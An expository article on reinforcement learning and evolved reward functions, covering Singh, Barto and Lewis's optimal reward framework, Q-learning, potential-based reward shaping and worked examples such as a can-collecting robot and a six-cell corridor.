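# Why evolution can favour reward functions that teach better than fitness itself

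## Fitness, reward and learning within a lifetime

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical signal called reward. Animal learning inspired many of its core methods. Animals also change their behaviour in response to its consequences, and food, pain or the sight of something new can make them more or less likely to act the same way again. An engineer chooses which events are rewarding for a robot, whereas natural selection has chosen them for animals by favouring individuals that left more descendants. Selection acts on fitness, a score for an individual's whole life, while a reward function is the rule inside an animal or a program that turns what happens to it into reward.

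Reward can differ from fitness. People and other animals enjoy sweet tastes, play and exploration, though none of these is itself reproductive success. In 2009 the computer scientists Satinder Singh and Andrew Barto and the psychologist Richard Lewis gave a formal account of why selection might favour this difference. In their account, a learner with limited time, senses or computing power may end up fitter by following a reward that differs from fitness. Researchers have tested the idea mainly in simulations, where fitness is often a simple measure, such as the amount of food an agent eats in its life.

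### A robot that collects cans

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduces the basic terms with a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. A state is the information about the situation that the robot's learning agent can use to choose an action. Here the agent distinguishes only two states, high charge and low charge. In either state it can send the robot to search for cans or have it wait for someone to bring one. When the charge is low, it can also send the robot back to its charger. After each action the agent receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward is 1 for each can, 0 for going to the charger, and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. Searching yields more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery.

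A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". To compare policies, the agent needs some total of reward over time. Most methods use a discounted total, in which a reward that arrives k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^(k−1), where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a can collected a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% as much as a can collected at the next step. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the robot would never go to its charger, since waiting sometimes brings in a can and recharging never does.

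The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, and the agent's learned estimates of these totals make up its value function. The *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's book describes rewards as primary and values as secondary, because values are predictions of reward. Agents nevertheless choose actions by value. For example, recharging earns the robot no immediate reward, but it leads to a state from which the robot can collect many cans, so a good value function ranks that state highly.

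An agent has to learn values from experience, so if it always takes the action it currently rates best, it may never find out that another is better. But if it keeps trying other actions, it gives up reward that it already knows how to get. A common compromise is to take a random action with some small probability ε and the best-rated action the rest of the time.

### Q-learning and planning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to learn values, and several of the simulations of evolved reward use it. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. When an action has led to a reward r and a new state s′, the agent changes one entry:

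Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the estimated value of the best action b available in the new state. Multiplying it by the discount factor γ and adding the reward just received gives a new estimate of the value of the action taken. The bracket is the difference between this new estimate and the old one, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate.

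Suppose the robot's charge is low, its table gives searching and recharging a value of 2 each, and the best action under high charge has a value of 4. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.1. The robot searches, the battery dies, and a rescuer recharges it. The fresh estimate is −3 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6, so the entry for searching falls from 2 to 1.86. On another occasion, the robot recharges. The fresh estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the entry for recharging rises from 2 to 2.16. After one trial of each action, the robot prefers recharging, even though recharging has never given it any reward.

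Q-learning provably finds the correct values, and with them the best policy for the reward it receives, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks suitably. This guarantee applies in the limit of endless experience and doesn't cover how much reward the agent will collect in a life of fixed length, including while it is still making mistakes. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a grid in which the shortest route to a goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100, and one action in ten is random. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, so it walks along the edge and occasionally makes a random move that takes it over. Sarsa, a related method, updates its values using the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. It learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more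 reward during training, even though Q-learning has the better estimate of the best path.

Some agents also learn a model, an estimate of how the environment responds to each action. The can-collecting robot could record how often a search on low charge ends with a flat battery and how many cans a search usually finds. It could then plan by computing the likely results of different courses of action before trying any of them. A single flat battery can then affect many later decisions, because the robot can reuse the record of it in each new calculation. A model has to be fairly accurate to be useful, so where an accurate one is hard to build, a method without a model, such as plain Q-learning, may do better.

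### Selection over lives, learning within them

Selection and learning both improve behaviour, but learning uses much more information. The *Introduction* illustrates this with noughts and crosses. An evolutionary method plays many games with a fixed policy, counts the wins, and keeps or discards the whole policy. If the policy wins, every part of it gets credit, including its rules for positions that never came up. A method that learns values adjusts its estimates move by move, so it can identify which positions led to the win.

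Natural selection resembles the first method in that it acts on the outcome of a whole life, which is known too late for the individual to use. Learning within a lifetime needs a signal early enough to act on, and the reward function supplies one. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe two nested searches. The outer search selects reward functions by fitness. The inner search happens within each life, as an agent uses its reward function to learn values and a policy for the particular environment it was born into.

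In the simulations of Singh and colleagues, agents discount future reward with γ = 0.99 as they learn, but fitness is the undiscounted total of food eaten. A meal near the end of a life of 10,000 steps therefore adds as much to fitness as the first. Even when an agent is rewarded only for eating, its objective is not exactly the same as fitness.

Evolution and learning within a lifetime can also pick up different regularities. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an animal whose food tends to occur in places with certain features. If those features stay the same over many generations, selection can make them rewarding in themselves. It cannot do the same for one particular spot if the food there will be gone a generation later. The animal has to learn that spot for itself, and it stores what it learns in its value function.

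### Primary and secondary reward

Psychologists make a related distinction between primary reward, whose effect is built in from birth, and secondary reward, whose effect is learned. A sound that regularly comes just before food can become rewarding because it predicts food. In reinforcement learning, the output of the reward function corresponds to primary reward and the value function to secondary reward. A step into a higher-valued state reinforces the action that led there, even if no primary reward has arrived yet.

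In the mid-twentieth century, Clark Hull's drive theory held that all motivation came from bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, or from things an animal had learned to associate with relief from those needs. Curiosity fitted the theory badly. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no external reward. Other experimenters found that rats would cross electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places, and that under some conditions hungry rats explored when they could have eaten. Barto reviews two findings against the explanation that exploration had become a secondary reward because it had led to food in the past. Children begin to explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that association. The chance to explore also keeps its appeal when no primary reward follows it, whereas a secondary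 reward would lose its force.

This is good evidence that some rewards for exploring and handling things are primary, but it does not show that they raise fitness. The case for that rests on the plausible idea that an animal that knows its surroundings forages and escapes better, and on simulations that try to make this idea precise. Barto sees primary rewards as arising in roughly the same way as secondary ones. A secondary reward becomes rewarding during an animal's life because it predicts primary reward, while primary rewards become rewarding over generations because they predict evolutionary success.

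### Where an animal's reward comes from

Singh and colleagues divide an animal's environment into two parts. The external environment is the world beyond the skin. The internal environment is everything inside the animal except the component that learns from reward. It includes the muscles, sense organs, hormones and the critic, their name for the circuits that generate reward signals. The agent in reinforcement learning theory is therefore only part of the animal. Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show reward passing from an environment box to an agent box, and Singh and colleagues call it seriously misleading to read this as showing that an animal's reward comes from the outside world.

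On this view, every reward signal arises inside the body. The effect of a piece of fruit on learning depends on how the nervous system responds to it, so the same fruit produces a strong signal in a hungry animal and a weak one in an animal that has just eaten. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, point out that curiosity works the same way, because whether an event is surprising depends on what the animal already expects as well as on the event. They cite a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose artificial agents receive reward when their predictions improve. Such an agent gets no reward for predictions that are merely correct, so it has no incentive to stay with what it already knows.

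The critic counts as part of the environment because the agent cannot alter it at will. Sutton and Barto draw the boundary there because, they argue, the reward defines the agent's task and so must be beyond its control. Natural selection, however, can change the circuits that produce reward. These circuits are part of the body and vary between individuals, and if that variation is heritable, they can evolve as eyes or digestive systems do. The outside world does not determine which events they must respond to.

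### The natural first guess

If fitness is what ultimately matters, the obvious choice is to reward fitness itself, using what Singh and colleagues call a fitness-based reward function. Where fitness is the number of children, this function could give a reward of 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise, so that an agent's total reward over its life equals its fitness. Any other reward seems risky, because the agent may learn to collect it and neglect fitness.

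Sutton and Barto likewise advise engineers that the reward should tell a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should receive reward only for winning. If it also receives reward for taking the opponent's pieces, it may find a way to take many pieces and lose the game. A designer with useful knowledge about how to play should put it into the program's initial policy or value function, where later experience can correct it.

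The same book contains a case in which a reward of this kind failed. Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola trained a simulated glider to climb in rising air and judged it by the height it gained. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for the altitude gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. The glider did not learn from this reward over flights of realistic length. It learned to climb best when the reward came every second and combined the upward speed and upward acceleration of the wind around it, instead of measuring height. Upward wind is closely connected with climbing, however, so part of the benefit may have come from rewarding nearly the same thing sooner.

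Sutton and Barto point out that an animal cannot observe its own fitness, which depends on how many of its offspring survive to reproduce, and some may do so after it dies. It also cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, but it can taste them. A liking for certain tastes guided its ancestors fairly well, although the same liking can do harm where the available food has changed.

A defender of the first guess could still say that tastes and wind speeds are stand-ins for a signal that arrives too late or not at all, and that an agent able to register every gain in fitness as it happened would need no other reward. In a simulation, an experimenter can build such an agent and compare it with another that has the same senses, learning rule and lifespan but is also rewarded for something else. This comparison tests whether the second agent can end up fitter than the first.

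## The formal argument that the best reward need not be fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this comparison into a search problem. They evaluate each candidate reward function by letting the same kind of agent live with it through many environments. The optimal reward function produces the highest average fitness. Whether it resembles fitness depends as much on the agent as on its environment.

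### The definition

In the more general version that Singh and colleagues published a year later, the optimal reward function is

r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} 𝔼_{E∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r), E⟩} [ F(h) ]

The innermost term, h, is a history, the complete record of what one agent observed and did over its life. The fitness function F turns this history into a number, such as how many meals the agent ate. A is everything in the agent except its reward function, including its senses, memory, learning rule and settings such as the discount factor. A(r) is the agent with reward function r added. E is one environment, such as a particular placement of food and obstacles, and P gives the probability of each environment.

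The same agent with the same reward in the same environment can have many different histories, because the agent sometimes acts at random and the environment may be random too. The notation h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩ means that the history h is drawn at random from those A(r) could have in E. The inner 𝔼 averages over these possible histories, and the outer 𝔼 averages over environments. R is the set of candidate reward functions, and arg max gives the candidate with the highest average.

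The fitness function F can be any rule that scores an agent's whole life, so fitness need not be a sum of separate gains. In the 2009 version of the definition, reward depended only on the agent's current state. The later version lets reward depend on the agent's whole history, so an agent can receive reward for doing something it has not done for a long time.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, applied the same idea to engineering, with a human designer's score in place of fitness. He used a single environment instead of a distribution. This loses no generality, because a distribution amounts to one environment that begins by randomly selecting the agent's world. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which studies when reward can express a goal, uses the term "objective goals" when a designer holds the goal and a separate agent learns. The designer may then observe more than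 the agent.

### Why the optimal reward can never do worse

Let V(r) be the average fitness that the agent achieves with reward function r, and let r_F be a fitness-based reward function, whose total over a life equals the agent's fitness. If r_F belongs to the set R, then

V(r*) ≥ V(r_F)

The inequality holds because r* has the highest V in R by definition, and r_F is a member of R. For the same reason, r* does at least as well as a reward for turning in circles, if R contains one. The inequality is therefore no evidence about animals or learning. The important case is when the left side is strictly greater. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call this case weak mitigation, because the reward then makes up for some limitation of the agent.

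The condition that R contains r_F is easy to meet in a simulation, and Sorg met it in all his experiments. Animals cannot sense their own fitness, so r_F is not available to them, and the inequality applies only to an agent that could register every gain in fitness as it happened.

Even for such an agent, there are many fitness-based reward functions. Suppose every life lasts T steps and the agent receives an extra constant c at each step. Its total reward is then F(h) + cT, which ranks all lives in the same order as F(h). The constant can still change how the agent learns. With c = −0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, every long-run value falls by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. A Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero then overrates everything it has not yet tried, so each disappointing attempt pushes it towards something new. Singh and colleagues therefore compare other rewards with the best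 fitness-based reward they can find. Otherwise they might credit a new kind of reward with a gain that adding a constant would also have produced.

### Where a gain can come from

A strict gain is possible only if the agent achieves less fitness with the fitness-based reward than some other behaviour would have brought it. R must also contain a reward function that moves this particular agent towards better behaviour.

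Few agents behave perfectly, and a different reward can help an imperfect agent if its imperfect pursuit of that reward brings in more food than its imperfect pursuit of food would. Sorg raises the difficulty that an agent that is poor at maximising one reward will generally be poor at maximising others. But the agent need not maximise the different reward well, because only its fitness counts.

An agent can fall short because the events that raise fitness come too late or too rarely to learn from. For example, if a Q-learning agent's table starts at zero and its only reward is for food ten steps away, its first meal changes only the value of the last step. Each later trip carries the change back one more step, so the value of the first step isn't updated until the tenth trip. Rewards along the way would reach the early steps sooner. Sorg suggests that a chess program might do better if it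 were also rewarded for taking the opponent's queen, which is close to the kind of reward that Sutton and Barto warn against. Whether this reward helps depends on how the program responds to it.

A reward other than fitness can also do better when an agent's life is short, because fitness counts the mistakes the agent makes while learning. With a fitness-based reward, a method such as Q-learning may find the best policy only after the agent has missed many meals, or may not find it within the agent's lifetime.

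Sorg's Fish-or-Bait simulation shows that lifespan can strongly affect the best reward. A Q-learning agent lives on a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm adds 0.04 to its score and a fish adds 1, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it. For lifespans from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, Sorg searched for the best combination of rewards for eating a worm, eating a fish and doing neither.

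The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If it lives for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it has too little time left to benefit from the skill, so the best reward function strongly rewards worms and strongly punishes fish, even though a fish adds 25 times as much to the score. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward function rewards fish and punishes worms, which keeps the agent from eating its bait. With the best fitness-based reward, the agent turned to fishing only at lifespans of about 40,000 steps. The gain was small for the shorter lifespans, and the switch came later when Sorg made the agent act at random more often, so the thresholds are specific to this agent and this grid. Punishing the most valuable food also goes well beyond potential-based shaping, which adds reward in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged.

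A reward other than fitness can also help by compensating for limits on what the agent can perceive, represent or compute. An agent that cannot see food from a distance and does not remember where it has looked may search the same empty place repeatedly. A reward for going where it has not been lately can partly make up for the missing memory. If the agent's model is wrong about one region, a reward that keeps it away from there can prevent the resulting errors. If it plans only a few steps ahead, food farther away than that cannot affect its choice.

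### A corridor with food at one end

We can calculate the effect of limited planning in a small constructed example. An agent moves along a row of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with food in cell 5. When it enters cell 5, it eats, new food appears there, and the agent returns at once to cell 0. It can move left or right from cells 1 to 4, but only right from cell 0. It lives for 1,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of meals it eats.

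The agent knows the layout, so it has nothing to learn. Before each move, it adds up the reward that each possible sequence of d moves would bring and takes the first step of the best one. It picks at random between equally good actions, so it moves at random if it finds no reward within d steps. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) used this kind of planner in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*.

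Suppose first that the agent receives a reward of 1 for each meal and nothing else. With d = 0 it wanders at random. Let T_k be the average number of steps it then needs to get from cell k to cell k + 1. From cell 0 it can only go right, so T_0 = 1. From any later cell it goes right half the time. The other half, it steps back and has to return to cell k before it can try again, so

T_k = 1 + ½ (T_{k−1} + T_k), which gives T_k = T_{k−1} + 2

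Advancing one cell at a time therefore takes an average of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps, so reaching cell n from cell 0 takes n² steps on average. An agent that looks d steps ahead wanders until it reaches cell 5 − d, where the food comes within its horizon, and then walks the last d steps directly. It needs an average of (5 − d)² + d steps per meal.

If the agent also receives a reward of 0.1 for every step to the right, it can see by looking one step ahead that moving right earns more reward than moving left, so it walks straight to the food and eats every five steps. Its planning is no better than before, but its choices now match those of a far-sighted agent.

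Suppose instead that the addition is 2 for each entry into cell 2. This cell lies on the way to the food, so a designer might think of it as a milestone. The agent can step out of the cell and back in, which earns 2 every two steps, or 1 per step. A trip to the food takes five steps and earns 3 (2 for passing through the cell and 1 for the meal), or 0.6 per step. The agent therefore never eats. A longer planning horizon does not help, because stepping back and forth earns more of this reward.

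| Steps the agent looks ahead (d) | Average steps per meal, reward for eating only | Meals in a life, reward for eating only | Meals with 0.1 added per step right | Meals with 2 added per entry into cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 17 | 59 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 91 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 143 | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The reward for steps to the right brings 141 extra meals when d = 1, 109 when d = 2 and 57 when d = 3. It brings none when d = 0, because an agent that does not plan ignores all rewards, and none when d = 4, because that agent already walks straight to the food. Sorg and colleagues also found gains only at intermediate planning depths in a simulated foraging task.

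The size of a reward matters too, and its effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If the addition for cell 2 were 0.5 instead of 2, stepping back and forth would earn 0.25 per step and full trips would earn 0.3. An agent that planned its whole life ahead would then keep eating, while an agent that looked one step ahead would still turn back at cell 3 and starve.

Sutton and Barto's warning about rewards for subgoals applies exactly to the reward added for cell 2. Singh and colleagues agree that the warning is still good advice for designers who try to build knowledge into a reward by guesswork. But an outer search would discard the reward for cell 2 because it leads to no meals.

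### What the reward can hold and what the agent must learn

The reward for steps to the right works because the food lies to the right in every life. Suppose that in half of all environments the corridor runs the other way, with the start in cell 5 and the food in cell 0. An agent that has this reward and looks one step ahead would eat 200 meals in the original corridor, but in the reversed one it would keep turning back towards its start and eat none. Although half of the agents with this reward would starve, it is still the better of the two by the definition, because their average of 100 meals is higher than the 59 they would get if rewarded only for eating.

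A reward of 0.1 for entering any cell for the first time since the last meal would do better than either, with 200 meals in both environments. This reward uses the fact that the food always lies somewhere the agent has not been since it last ate. The direction of the food differs from life to life, so the agent has to learn it from experience.

Singh and colleagues expect this division of labour between reward and learning to hold generally, as in Barto's example of the foraging animal. The regularities that a reward can capture include the agent's own makeup. An individual has the same kind of eyes, memory and planning horizon as others of its type wherever it is born, so selection can fit the reward to these as well as to the outside world. An optimal reward function is therefore always optimal for a particular agent. For example, the reward for steps to the right in the first corridor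 greatly helps an agent with d = 1 but does not help one with d = 4.

In the first corridor, a fixed instinct to go right would also earn 200 meals, without any reward. Reward has an advantage over instinct only where the best behaviour varies from one life to another. If each animal is born into a different layout, no single route leads them all to food, but a reward for finding and opening things can lead different animals to learn different routes.

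The definition also applies equally to rewards for eating and rewards for play or exploration. In each case, selection favours the reward if the behaviour an agent learns from it raises fitness. Singh and colleagues conclude that extrinsic and intrinsic reward differ only in degree, by how directly the rewarded event leads to evolutionary success. Sex, for example, leads to it more directly than childhood play does.

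### Six kinds of agent

Sorg and colleagues defined six types of agent to show how the benefit of replacing a fitness-based reward depends on the agent's limits. Each type combines a reward with a design, which covers everything else about the agent. The reward is either the fitness-based one or whichever candidate leads to the highest fitness. The design is one an engineer has already chosen, the best that limited computing power allows, or the best of all possible rules for turning a history of observations into actions.

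We can use the corridor to put numbers on all six. Suppose existing agents look one step ahead, the most capable planner anyone could build looks two steps ahead, and the candidates include the reward for steps to the right.

| Reward | Existing design | Best feasible design | Best conceivable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | Type A: 59 meals | Type B: 91 meals | Type C: 200 meals |
| Best candidate | Type D: 200 meals | Type E: 200 meals | Type F: 200 meals |

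Moving right or down in the table never lowers fitness, because each move adds options and removes none. This ordering is true by definition, like the inequality between r* and r_F. Sorg and colleagues also propose two conjectures that the definitions do not guarantee.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that for many environments and many sets of feasible designs, type E does strictly better than type B. This comparison answers the objection that an engineer should improve the learner and leave the reward alone, since type B already has the best feasible learner. But finding the best feasible design is usually intractable, so their experiments compared types A and D, which share an unoptimised design. A gain in that comparison shows that a better reward helps a given agent, but not whether a better learner would have made that reward unnecessary.

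Their other conjecture is that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a different reward. They state it for types E and F, but their reason concerns types C and F. Sorg's thesis, which keeps only the four types in the last two columns, states it for C and F. Among all possible rules for choosing actions, at least one achieves the highest expected fitness. An agent that maximises its fitness-based reward perfectly already follows such a rule, so no other reward can improve on it. Sorg asserts the claim outright for agents that are unbounded in this sense.

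An unbounded agent in this sense can still have poor eyesight and a short life. But it draws every useful inference from what it has seen, and it weighs the downsides of finding out more against the benefit for the rest of its life. Poor senses and short lives can therefore make another reward better than fitness only in agents that handle these limits imperfectly. All real agents do, because handling them perfectly requires calculations that are intractable in general. In 2006, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels had proposed a related view of human preferences, in which the limitation is an imperfect understanding of the world.

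### An optimum without a process

The definition identifies the best reward function in a set but does not describe how natural selection could reach it. Singh and colleagues intended this, as one of their aims in 2009 was a framework that "does not commit to specific search processes". In their simulations they scored a long list of candidates one by one, which no natural population does. They later added that their argument concerns reward functions that confer an advantage over others, so it does not depend on finding the best one. This weaker requirement suits natural selection better, because selection can only favour some existing variants over others.

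An improvement has to arise before selection can favour it. In the corridor, any positive reward for steps to the right, however small, lets an agent that looks one step ahead get its 141 meals, so a slight mutation would be enough. An equally slight reward for entering cell 2 would starve the same agent. If a useful reward required several changes that each did harm without the others, selection might never produce it.

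The definition also keeps fixed some things that change in nature. The probabilities of the environments do not depend on how many other agents have the same reward, although in nature those agents might be eating the same food. The agent's design also stays the same while the reward varies, but in nature brains and lifespans evolve too. In Fish-or-Bait, for example, the best reward for a life of 25,000 steps makes the agent avoid fish. If an agent with this reward lived longer, it would fall behind one with the best reward for 26,000 steps.

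The definition also leaves out the computation needed to find a better reward. Bratman and colleagues use the term "strong mitigation" for cases where a better reward is still worth having once that computation is counted. A machine that uses part of its limited computing power to look for a better reward has less left for planning, and it might do better to use all of it for planning. They note that the computation used in the search matters less if the reward then remains in use for a long time. Evolution can spread the burden of the search in this way, because descendants inherit the reward without repeating the search. The burden falls instead on the individuals whose rewards led them to leave fewer offspring.

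## Reward shaping, which changes the signal but keeps the goal

Engineers were adding extra rewards to speed up learning well before Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward function. They call this reward shaping, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner's method of training animals through progressively harder tasks. Usually they want the agent to learn the same behaviour, only sooner. Shaping therefore offers a simpler explanation of why a reward other than fitness might help. The agent may need better feedback on its way to fitness, without changing its ultimate goal.

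Extra rewards can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and gave it a small bonus for travelling towards the goal. As Sorg recounts, the agent rode in circles until they also punished it for travelling away from the goal. Until then, it had earned the bonus during part of each circle, with no penalty for the rest.

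### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. The potential works like height on a map, so the agent gains by climbing and loses by descending. Without discounting (γ = 1), a lap that ends where it began earns exactly nothing.

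To see why the best policy survives, suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on up to sₙ. Its discounted total of extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

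Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make an inferior policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other changes can be harmless in a known environment. For example, the corridor's reward of 0.1 for each step to the right is not potential-based, because an agent can collect it repeatedly by stepping back and forth, but walking straight to the food still earns more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all reward changes that preserve the best policies.

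In the corridor, shaping can produce the whole gain of 141 meals without changing the goal. Cell k gets a potential of 0.1 × k, and the shaping term leaves out discounting because the corridor's planner does not discount. A step to the right then adds 0.1 to the reward, and a step to the left subtracts 0.1. The step that brings a meal also returns the agent to cell 0, so its reward is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An agent that looks one step ahead always prefers to go right, and it eats 200 meals instead of 59.

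Under the theorem, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a limited agent may not follow that policy. Suppose cell 2 has a potential of 2 and every other cell has 0. An agent that planned its whole life would lose at most two meals, because its extra reward over a life can never total more than 2. In cell 3, an agent that looks only one step ahead would see a reward of 2 for turning back and none for going on. It would starve, as it did when every entry into cell 2 earned 2 and leaving carried no penalty.

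### A head start in learning

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that shaping has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as changing its starting values. One agent receives the shaping reward, while another instead starts with Φ(s) added to its table entry for every action in state s. If the two have the same experiences, they make exactly the same changes to their tables.

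The can-collecting robot illustrates this. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.1, and let the potential be 2 for low charge and 4 for high charge. A robot whose table starts at zero recharges and receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, which raises its entry for recharging from 0 to 0.16. A second robot gets no shaping reward but starts with entries of 2 under low charge and 4 under high charge, as in the earlier example. Recharging raises its entry from 2 to 2.16, which is also an increase of 0.16.

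The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most learning agents choose by comparing actions within a state, including those that usually take the best-rated action and occasionally a random one. The two robots therefore choose each action with the same probability. Wiewiora's result also applies to Sarsa and related methods.

An agent's starting values matter less as it gains experience. If Q-learning has enough experience to find the correct values, it finds the same best policy whatever values it started with. Shaping therefore affects behaviour less and less, even though the agent keeps receiving the extra reward.

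To find the best fitness-based reward in Fish-or-Bait, Sorg added a constant c to every reward. This is the simplest kind of shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. His comparison therefore allowed for a head start that was equal in all states, but he did not try potentials that differed between states. A suitable one might also have got the agent fishing well before 40,000 steps, so the experiment does not show whether the agent needed a different goal or only a good head start.

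### How much experience shaping saves

A poor potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when an agent must find a goal and its values start too low, the time it takes to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the values start high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially.

Even with a perfect potential, how well shaping works depends on the learner's starting values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested Q-learning on a 25 × 25 grid in which each state's potential was its true value under the best policy. The correct shaped value is then 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. If the table also starts at 0, trying the best action for the first time doesn't raise its value above the others, so the agent goes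 on trying worse ones. If the table starts slightly below 0, the best action's value rises above the others the first time the agent takes it.

Theoretical results differ by type of learner. According to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), Dann and colleagues showed in 2022 that shaping does not directly affect the learning efficiency of agents that explore by taking occasional random actions. Their efficiency depends on how optimistic the starting values are relative to the potential. Gupta and colleagues proved in the same year that some forms of shaping speed up learners that build a model. In a test on a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found only marginal gains in learning speed, although results were less sensitive to the size of potential-based rewards than to the size of ordinary extra rewards. There is no general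 figure for how much experience shaping saves.

An outer search can look for good potentials. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning* (2008), Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya used an evolutionary algorithm to select potential-based rewards together with the settings that control learning and exploration. The aim was to help agents both find a first solution and settle on a reliable policy sooner. Elfwing had described the approach in a 2007 thesis on evolution and learning in robots, much of which used a simulation of the Cyber Rodent, a robot built for such experiments.

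This work supports the idea that selection can improve a reward function. But the search was limited to potential-based rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged, so it could not test whether a reward that changed the best policy would have done better. The learning settings also evolved, so a gain over an agent with the original settings would not measure the benefit of the reward alone.

### Agents that never reach the best policy

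Singh and colleagues reply that preserving the best policy is of little use to an agent that never reaches it, for example because its life is too short. This is a fair objection to relying on the theorem, but it does not show that shaping would do worse than other rewards. Shaping has its strongest effect early in life, and Singh and colleagues did not include potential-based rewards in their comparisons.

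Their argument from changing environments is stronger. In one version of their simulated box world, food appears only in the second half of life. Until then, the agent would be learning that boxes bring no food, so a shaping reward for handling them would help only if its influence lasted into the second half. A lasting reward for opening boxes avoids this problem.

Shaping is least useful to an agent that misunderstands its environment in a way that experience does not correct. In the hidden-food test, the agent cannot see food at a distance, yet it plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant. At every step it computes the best policy for this mistaken model. The shaping terms cancel in the model as they do in the real environment, leaving the best policy unchanged. Whatever potentials a designer attaches to the agent's observations, the agent will compute the same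 policy and get stuck in the same places. To do better in the real environment, it needs a reward that changes which policy is best in its model.

### Evaluation scores at the end of a planning tree

Sorg took the argument further by comparing shaping with a standard method in game-playing programs. A chess program cannot plan to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and gives each position it reaches a score for how promising it looks. The possible sequences of moves form a tree, and the final positions are its leaves. For a planner that looks H steps ahead, a leaf score L changes the total for each sequence to

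(reward collected over H steps) + γᴴ L(s_H)

If L is the potential in a shaping reward, the cancellation gives the same total minus L(s₀). Every plan starts from the agent's current position, s₀, so subtracting L(s₀) doesn't change how the plans compare. Shaping and leaf scores therefore rank plans the same way.

Unlike either of these, a general reward function can distinguish between two routes that begin and end in the same states and earn the same original reward, because it can give extra reward for a state or action in the middle of one route.

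This freedom does not help a planner, such as the agent in the corridor, that examines every possibility correctly but stops too soon. If the leaf scores equal the true value of continuing from each leaf, they replace exactly the part of the future that the planner missed. Sorg concludes that, for this kind of planner, the best general reward does no better than the best shaping reward.

Many practical planners also make errors before they reach the leaves. Sparse sampling samples only a few random outcomes of each action, so an unlucky sample can make a good action look poor. When it picks the highest of several noisy estimates, it also tends to pick one that is too high. UCT simulates whole sequences of actions and directs later simulations towards actions that have done well, but its averages still include the poor actions from early simulations.

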